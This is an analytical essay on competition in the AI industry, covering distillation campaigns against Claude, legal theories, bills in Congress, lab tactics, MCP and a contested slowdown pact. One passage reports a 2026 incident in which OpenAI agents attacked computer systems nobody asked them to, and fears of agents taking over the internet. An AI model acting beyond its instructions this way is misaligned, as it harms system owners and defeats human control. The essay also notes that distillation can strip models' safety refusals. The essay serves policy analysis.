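Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 AI tools and found that the great majority of providers could change their terms at any time. A laboratory could therefore widen its clause to cover a new kind of competitor. About half the tools required customers to take disputes to private arbitration, but many of those clauses exempted intellectual property disputes, which the provider could still take to court. It is doubtful that this exception would cover a dispute over outputs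 if the provider has no property in them.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most detailed, followed by OpenAI's, while Google and DeepSeek had few specific clauses. The vaguer terms left researchers to guess what they were allowed to do. xAI's terms require disputes to be settled in Texas, and DeepSeek's in Hangzhou.

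In practice a laboratory enforces its terms by closing the customer's account, which is quick and needs no judge, much as a Marconi operator could leave a call unanswered. This works best against established companies that use their own names and have a reputation to lose. A bank's lawyers might forbid its engineers to train even a small in-house model on Claude's answers, while a foreign laboratory with nothing at stake in America ignores the terms.

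### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI labs routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, distills its larger Gemini models into the cheap and fast Gemini Flash models.

In the version of distillation that Google researchers described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and the teacher gives a 70 per cent chance that it is a wolf, 28 per cent that it is a husky and 2 per cent that it is a cat. Training adjusts the student to reduce its error, −Σ *p* ln *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each answer and *q* is the student's. A student that gives 70, 15 and 15 per cent has an error of 0.82. If it learns to match the teacher, the error falls to 0.68. With an ordinary label that gives only the right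 answer, "wolf", the error would be 0.36 in both cases, so the student would learn nothing from the photograph about how much more a wolf resembles a husky than a cat.

A competitor usually can't get these probabilities from a closed model, but it can train its own model on the closed model's written answers. It can also use the closed model to grade its own model's answers, then train on the grades.

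DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 gives some idea of how much distillation can achieve. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's worked reasoning. The small model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition for schools, while a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error solved 47 per cent. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its complete reasoning, whereas OpenAI began to hide its models' complete reasoning from users in 2024.

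Distillation doesn't copy the weights or the code, and Toner stresses that it cannot be used to steal a whole model. A competitor still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from. According to Asia Times, the White House condemned Chinese distillation in an April 2026 memo but accepted that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

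Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of total | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning and grading answers |
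| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Coding, using tools and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said that it had identified each laboratory with high confidence and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports government action against the Chinese laboratories, but acknowledges that the public evidence still comes mostly from the companies that say they were the victims.

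The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much each laboratory gained. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of China's most powerful models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Toner thinks distillation helps them but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1 mainly to a change in its own training method.

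The access would have been cheap compared with developing a leading model. Suppose a typical answer contains 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the price is $15 per million tokens. Each answer then costs 3 cents, and 16 million answers cost $480,000. Even if the answers were ten times as long, they would cost less than $5 million.

In June Anthropic made an accusation involving larger numbers. It told two senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment (Johnson,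 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

### Is distillation theft?

The laboratories argue on commercial grounds that distillation lets competitors avoid most of the cost of research. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that a laboratory has to recover its training costs through subscriptions and usage fees. If a competitor copies much of a model's ability and gives the result away, the laboratory may not earn enough to pay for the next model. Patent owners make the same argument, but here no government has granted a patent.

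They also argue that distillation threatens security. Anthropic warns that a distilled model probably won't keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help develop biological weapons, and that Chinese companies could pass the model's abilities to the army. It adds that distillation weakens American chip export limits, which are meant to preserve the country's lead. The White House memo also warned that developers could strip out safety protections, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

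Sokhansanj accepts that the campaigns deserve a response but argues that the law does not make distillation theft. Copyright does not cover it, because a distiller never sees the code and the outputs usually have no copyright. Copying a model's behaviour does not in itself use a patented method, and the laboratories haven't claimed that it does. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, not theft.

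It is less clear whether trade secret law prohibits distillation. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because anyone with an account can obtain them. But one appeals court let a company sue over the mass copying of insurance quotes from its public website, because the copies could add up to a large part of a private database. Toner similarly suggests that a distiller who recreated a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Sokhansanj thinks the insurance case is too different to help the laboratories, since it also involved copied software. He agrees that trade secret law could help them if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but sees no evidence that they have. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but not that it had succeeded.

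He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a more promising basis for a lawsuit. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. An ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not break the law, but someone who uses a false identity to return after Anthropic has cut off their access might.

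Fedasiuk similarly wants the United States to punish large-scale fraud but leave distillation itself alone, since every laboratory uses it and nobody could enforce a ban. Musk testified in 2026 that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and admitted that xAI had done some of this with OpenAI's models. The laboratories also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Sokhansanj argues that giving them new rights over their models' outputs would let them learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them.

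Sokhansanj makes the stronger argument about current law. His answer to the security concern is weaker, because a model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer obtained the training data lawfully. He recommends that a government body test whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before Congress adopts stronger rules. Targeting fraud would also leave the labs with little protection against a competitor that bought access openly, since they would have to rely on contract clauses that courts may not enforce.

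### Shared warnings and the bills in Congress

Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. However, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

The White House memo promised to promote wider sharing, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Just Security asks the antitrust agencies to issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said that antitrust law should not block the sharing of genuine security information. Such guidance would need limits. Three competitors that tell each other about fake accounts are protecting themselves from fraud, but if they also agreed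 on which start-ups to refuse as customers, they would be doing something closer to what RCA's partners did with their patents.

Current export controls do not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. The main bill to fill the gap is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, or H.R. 8283, introduced in April 2026. It would have these main effects:

- The government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted abilities from American models, and would publish a list of them.
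- The Commerce Department would decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them.
- The president could freeze their American property but would not have to.
- The laboratories could share information with the government voluntarily and in confidence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve an amended version of the bill (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), called on the government to enact it and put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.

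The AI Cyber Defense Act, a newer and milder proposal that a Republican and a Democrat announced in October, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

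Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and in September three security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Both bills target foreign companies, so neither would help an American laboratory keep out an American competitor.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

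If secrecy and contract terms shut competitors out, the best open-weight models should be falling further behind. Just Security put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Pat Harrigan, the Republican behind the AI Cyber Defense Act, puts the American lead over other countries at six to 12 months, as Johnson reported in October 2026. That range includes the seven-month average, so there is no clear sign that the gap has widened. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models the company tested.

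These figures are rough. The estimates in months cover all foreign models, not only open-weight ones, and Moonshot was describing its own product. Benchmarks may overstate a distilled model's ability, because it can do well on familiar kinds of test and worse on unusual work. They also exclude any stronger models that the labs have not released.

It is hard to say how much wider the gap would be without distillation. Kimi K3's strong results are consistent with the White House's accusation against Moonshot, but Fedasiuk points out that Moonshot also developed some abilities itself, such as having many AI agents work together. He expects that stopping the large distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. A laboratory can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if a court later decides that its developer broke the law.

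A lead of about seven months is still worth a lot to a laboratory with billions of dollars in annual revenue, because some customers will pay more for the best model available. But the laboratory can charge that premium only for work that older models cannot do. Suppose a law firm needs a model that can check contracts reliably, and the first one good enough is a closed model released in September. If open-weight models are seven months behind, many companies can offer the firm an open-weight model that does the same work by the following April, and they will compete on price. The laboratory that made the closed model then has to cut its price or offer something better.

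## How an AI firm could use these tools to stay dominant

To stay dominant, an AI laboratory would have to stop cheaper models from catching up with its own. Secrecy, contract terms and patents have so far failed to do this, but a laboratory could also stop selling its best model, favour its own products over its customers', control how AI systems connect to other software, agree terms with its main rivals, or persuade the government to protect it.

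### Why a few firms might keep the market

Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a firm must recover $100 from each customer if it has 10 million of them, but $1,000 from each if it has one million. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that such economies of scale could concentrate the market over time, although they found fierce competition among the leading firms at the time.

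In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj argue that the market will probably have few competitors, because a few firms tightly control what an entrant needs besides a good idea, such as large-scale computing. They think the best hope for open models may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken other giants. Chinese developers of open-weight models now have much the same effect.

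Data may also help the leaders. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe a loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. They cite a study which found that half of American listed companies disappear within about ten and a half years of their first day of trading. They attribute the longer survival of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft partly to such loops.

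The market for AI models is already concentrated, but its leader has changed. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40 per cent of the $37 billion that businesses spent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, according to figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). OpenAI had led two years earlier. Economies of scale may therefore protect a small group of firms, but not any one firm's position within it.

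### Keeping the best model in-house

A competitor must be able to query a model to distil it. A laboratory could therefore keep its strongest model for its own researchers, use it to develop the next one, and sell only older models.

This would matter most if AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He has inside knowledge, but he also has a product to promote. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to develop, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and a follower goes through the same stages exactly seven months behind. The leader would be one generation ahead at month 12 and three ahead at month 23.

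| Month | Leader's generation | Follower's generation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1 |

The follower is never more than seven months behind, but the gap grows from one generation to three. If the leader's fourth generation could do things that the follower's first could not, such as designing better chips, the leader might make its lead permanent. This is probably the best argument that an AI firm could stay dominant even though Bell and Xerox could not.

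The argument depends on each generation arriving faster than the last. If every generation took 12 months, the follower would never be more than one generation behind. Better AI can suggest more experiments and write the code for them, but somebody still has to run them on a limited number of chips, and the easiest improvements may come first. Followers also have AI systems that speed up their research. And withholding a model hides only its outputs, so an engineer who leaves can still take the idea behind it to a competitor.

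Withholding its best product also costs an AI firm revenue. Brookings cites an estimate by the bank J.P. Morgan that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to earn investors a 10 per cent return on its planned infrastructure. In early 2026 OpenAI had annual revenue of about $20 billion and planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years. Even over ten years, that is $140 billion a year, or seven times its revenue. A company in that position can hardly afford to withhold its best product for long, especially if a competitor is selling one that is just as good.

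A laboratory could avoid some of this cost by using the withheld model to make money in other industries, such as drug development or financial trading. It would then have to compete with established firms in those industries, and a new drug would still need clinical trials.

### Competing with customers

The laboratories have already begun to move into their customers' businesses. Cursor, a coding tool, was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched its own, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply.

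An AI firm that supplies its competitors can cut them off. In 2025, Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf, a coding company, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before GPT-5's launch. It blocked xAI's access in January 2026.

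A price squeeze would be less obvious. Suppose a coding company pays a laboratory $40 a month for each user's access to a model and has $5 of other costs, so it must charge at least $45 to break even. The laboratory spends $20 a month to run the model for each user. If it sells its own tool for $42 and also has $5 of other costs, it earns $17 per user, $3 less than it would earn by selling access. The coding company cannot match the $42 price without losing money.

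The squeeze fails if the coding company can buy an equally good model elsewhere for $30. Brookings similarly argues that cutting customers off hurts only those with no alternative, and that in March 2026 customers could choose among several strong American models and cheap Chinese open-weight ones. However, it warns that the three leading laboratories all sell business software and have terms that restrict competitors. If all three refused the same customer, only the open-weight models would be left.

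### When the law makes a firm deal with its rivals

American law would seldom stop these refusals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, a successor to one of the Baby Bells, was slow to connect competitors to its local network. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not also require it to. The Court reasoned that forced sharing could discourage firms from investing and would make judges set prices, a job they are poorly suited to.

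The Court left a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that the larger firm wanted to harm the smaller one. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is partly similar, since Anthropic also ended a voluntary arrangement that had presumably made money. But the exception applies only to monopolists, and American courts rarely find that a firm with a 40 per cent share has a monopoly. In *linkLine* (2009) the Court also ruled out price-squeeze claims against a firm that has no duty to supply the competitor.

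European courts have required more sharing. In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters had used copyright in their programme listings to stop a company from publishing a weekly guide to all channels, and the Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings. *IMS Health* (2004), about a format for German pharmaceutical sales data, set out the conditions for requiring a licence. The rival must be unable to compete without the protected material and must intend to offer a new product that customers want. The refusal must also lack a good reason and eliminate all competition in the market the rival wants to enter. In *Microsoft* (2007), a lower European court upheld an order for the company to disclose how Windows computers communicated with servers. It accepted that a refusal could meet the new-product condition by holding back technical progress, even if it had not blocked a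 specific new product.

A coding company could rarely show that it needed one particular AI model, as long as others were just as good. The Android Auto ruling might help it more, because AI laboratories built their platforms for outsiders to use, as Google did with Android Auto. But the European rules, like the American ones, apply only to a dominant firm, and the laboratory might be able to justify refusing access on security grounds.

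Courts can go further once a firm has broken the law. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on its users' searches and clicks, and to sell them search results for up to five years. He banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app, but did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Both Google and the government appealed.

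The order could help other AI firms, because a chatbot needs search results to answer questions about recent events, but it does not give them Gemini's weights or training methods. It came almost five years after the government sued, long enough for an AI firm to train several generations of models. Brookings would prefer a rule banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but says this would require a new law, which it considers unlikely.

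### The connections between agents and other software

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar, a database or an online shop. Without a common standard, developers must write 1,000 connectors to link 10 AI systems to 100 programs. With a standard, they need to write only 110, one for each system and each program.

Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A program that supports MCP sends the AI system a list of the actions it offers and the information each one needs. For example, a calendar might offer an action called "create event" that needs a title and a time. The model chooses an action and fills in the details, and the program carries it out and returns the result.

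A firm that owned this interface could use it against competitors, as IBM did with the connections to its disk drives. Anthropic instead published MCP for anyone to use. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and in December that year Anthropic handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Openness made commercial sense for Anthropic, which had fewer consumers than OpenAI and needed other companies to write connectors, something they would have had less reason to do for a private standard.

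A firm could still add private features to an open standard. It could run the main directory of connected programs and list its own first, or handle payments and logins in a way that only its agents support. If an assistant holds three years of a user's instructions, contacts and approved purchases, and the user cannot export them, switching to a slightly better assistant will not be worth the trouble of starting again. AI makes this kind of lock-in easier to escape because it can write connectors and convert records with little effort, much as it can convert CUDA code, but it can only convert records it has permission to read.

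The owners of popular programs may therefore have more power to shut out rivals than the AI laboratories do. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule. A firm that owns both a popular program and an AI model, such as Meta, Google or Microsoft, could exclude rivals this way more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI could.

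### The public agreement to slow down

The leading laboratories could also protect themselves by competing less with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington in July 2026 to support an international system for slowing AI development. In his 12 September essay, Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thought the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some of these discussions.

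Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI would begin without waiting for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief then acknowledged that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. It seeks triple damages and an order to stop. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers do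 not claim that the safety concerns are false, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers still have to prove that the companies agreed to something. Executives can say that a slowdown would be wise without promising one another to slow down, and companies can work together on safety tests without delaying a product. The subscribers would also have to show that models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have, even though Amodei was saying at the time that progress had sped up.

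The safety case for cooperation starts from the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet, and argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped alone would mostly give up its place to a less careful one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) therefore argues that a pause must be collective and that each company must be able to check the others.

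Those same features make the agreement look like a cartel. Suppose two laboratories each spend $20 billion a year improving their models. If only one cuts its spending to $10 billion, it saves $10 billion but loses customers worth $15 billion. If both cut together, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers. The agreement would be profitable whether or not AI was dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge the companies' motives from the agreement alone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only mean that careful companies would not lose out, but customers would lose the benefit of faster improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead when he made them.

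American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. Even when courts apply a more flexible test, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional association's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient if each laboratory made a separate contract with an independent auditor, which would test models and order a pause when one proved dangerous. But one company's failed test would still hold back other companies' products.

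Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. But a letter would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing, so it would not remove the risk that worries the companies' lawyers. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

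An agreement among the leaders to slow down would protect their lead only if somebody could make the followers slow down too. If the leaders halve their pace and followers seven months behind keep theirs, the followers catch up in 14 months. The agreement could still raise the leaders' profits for a while.

### Protection on grounds of security

A government could shut out an AI firm's rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) later proposed a law with compulsory testing, embedded outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

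The effect on competition depends on the rule. A speed limit that applies only to the most advanced models would slow the leaders first and help others catch up. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar argument in August, telling critics that his proposals would slow the leading firms. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would have the opposite effect. Anthropic and OpenAI could comply by switching the model off, but no open-weight developer could comply. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares such rules to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug could pass it.

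Lobbying for these rules is cheap and nearly always legal. In *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that companies do not break the Sherman Act by campaigning together for a law, even if they want it to harm their competitors. The rules might also be justified, because an open-weight model that helped people make biological weapons would be dangerous even if the firms lobbying to ban it stood to gain.

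The companies have had little success so far. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On 29 September six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the accord's message to be that the companies should press ahead and police themselves.

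Even a friendly American government could not keep competing models out of other countries, and a firm would need much more than such help to stay dominant permanently. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, because AI systems can be copied exactly and need not die or change their goals. But the institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. No patent, contract or interface gives a company that power, so it would have to depend on a state or overpower one.

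A firm that depends on a state can also lose that state's support. The Defense Department helped save the Bell System from a break-up in the 1950s but could not save it in the 1980s. In March 2026, according to Brookings, the department was considering whether to stop using Anthropic, its preferred AI supplier.
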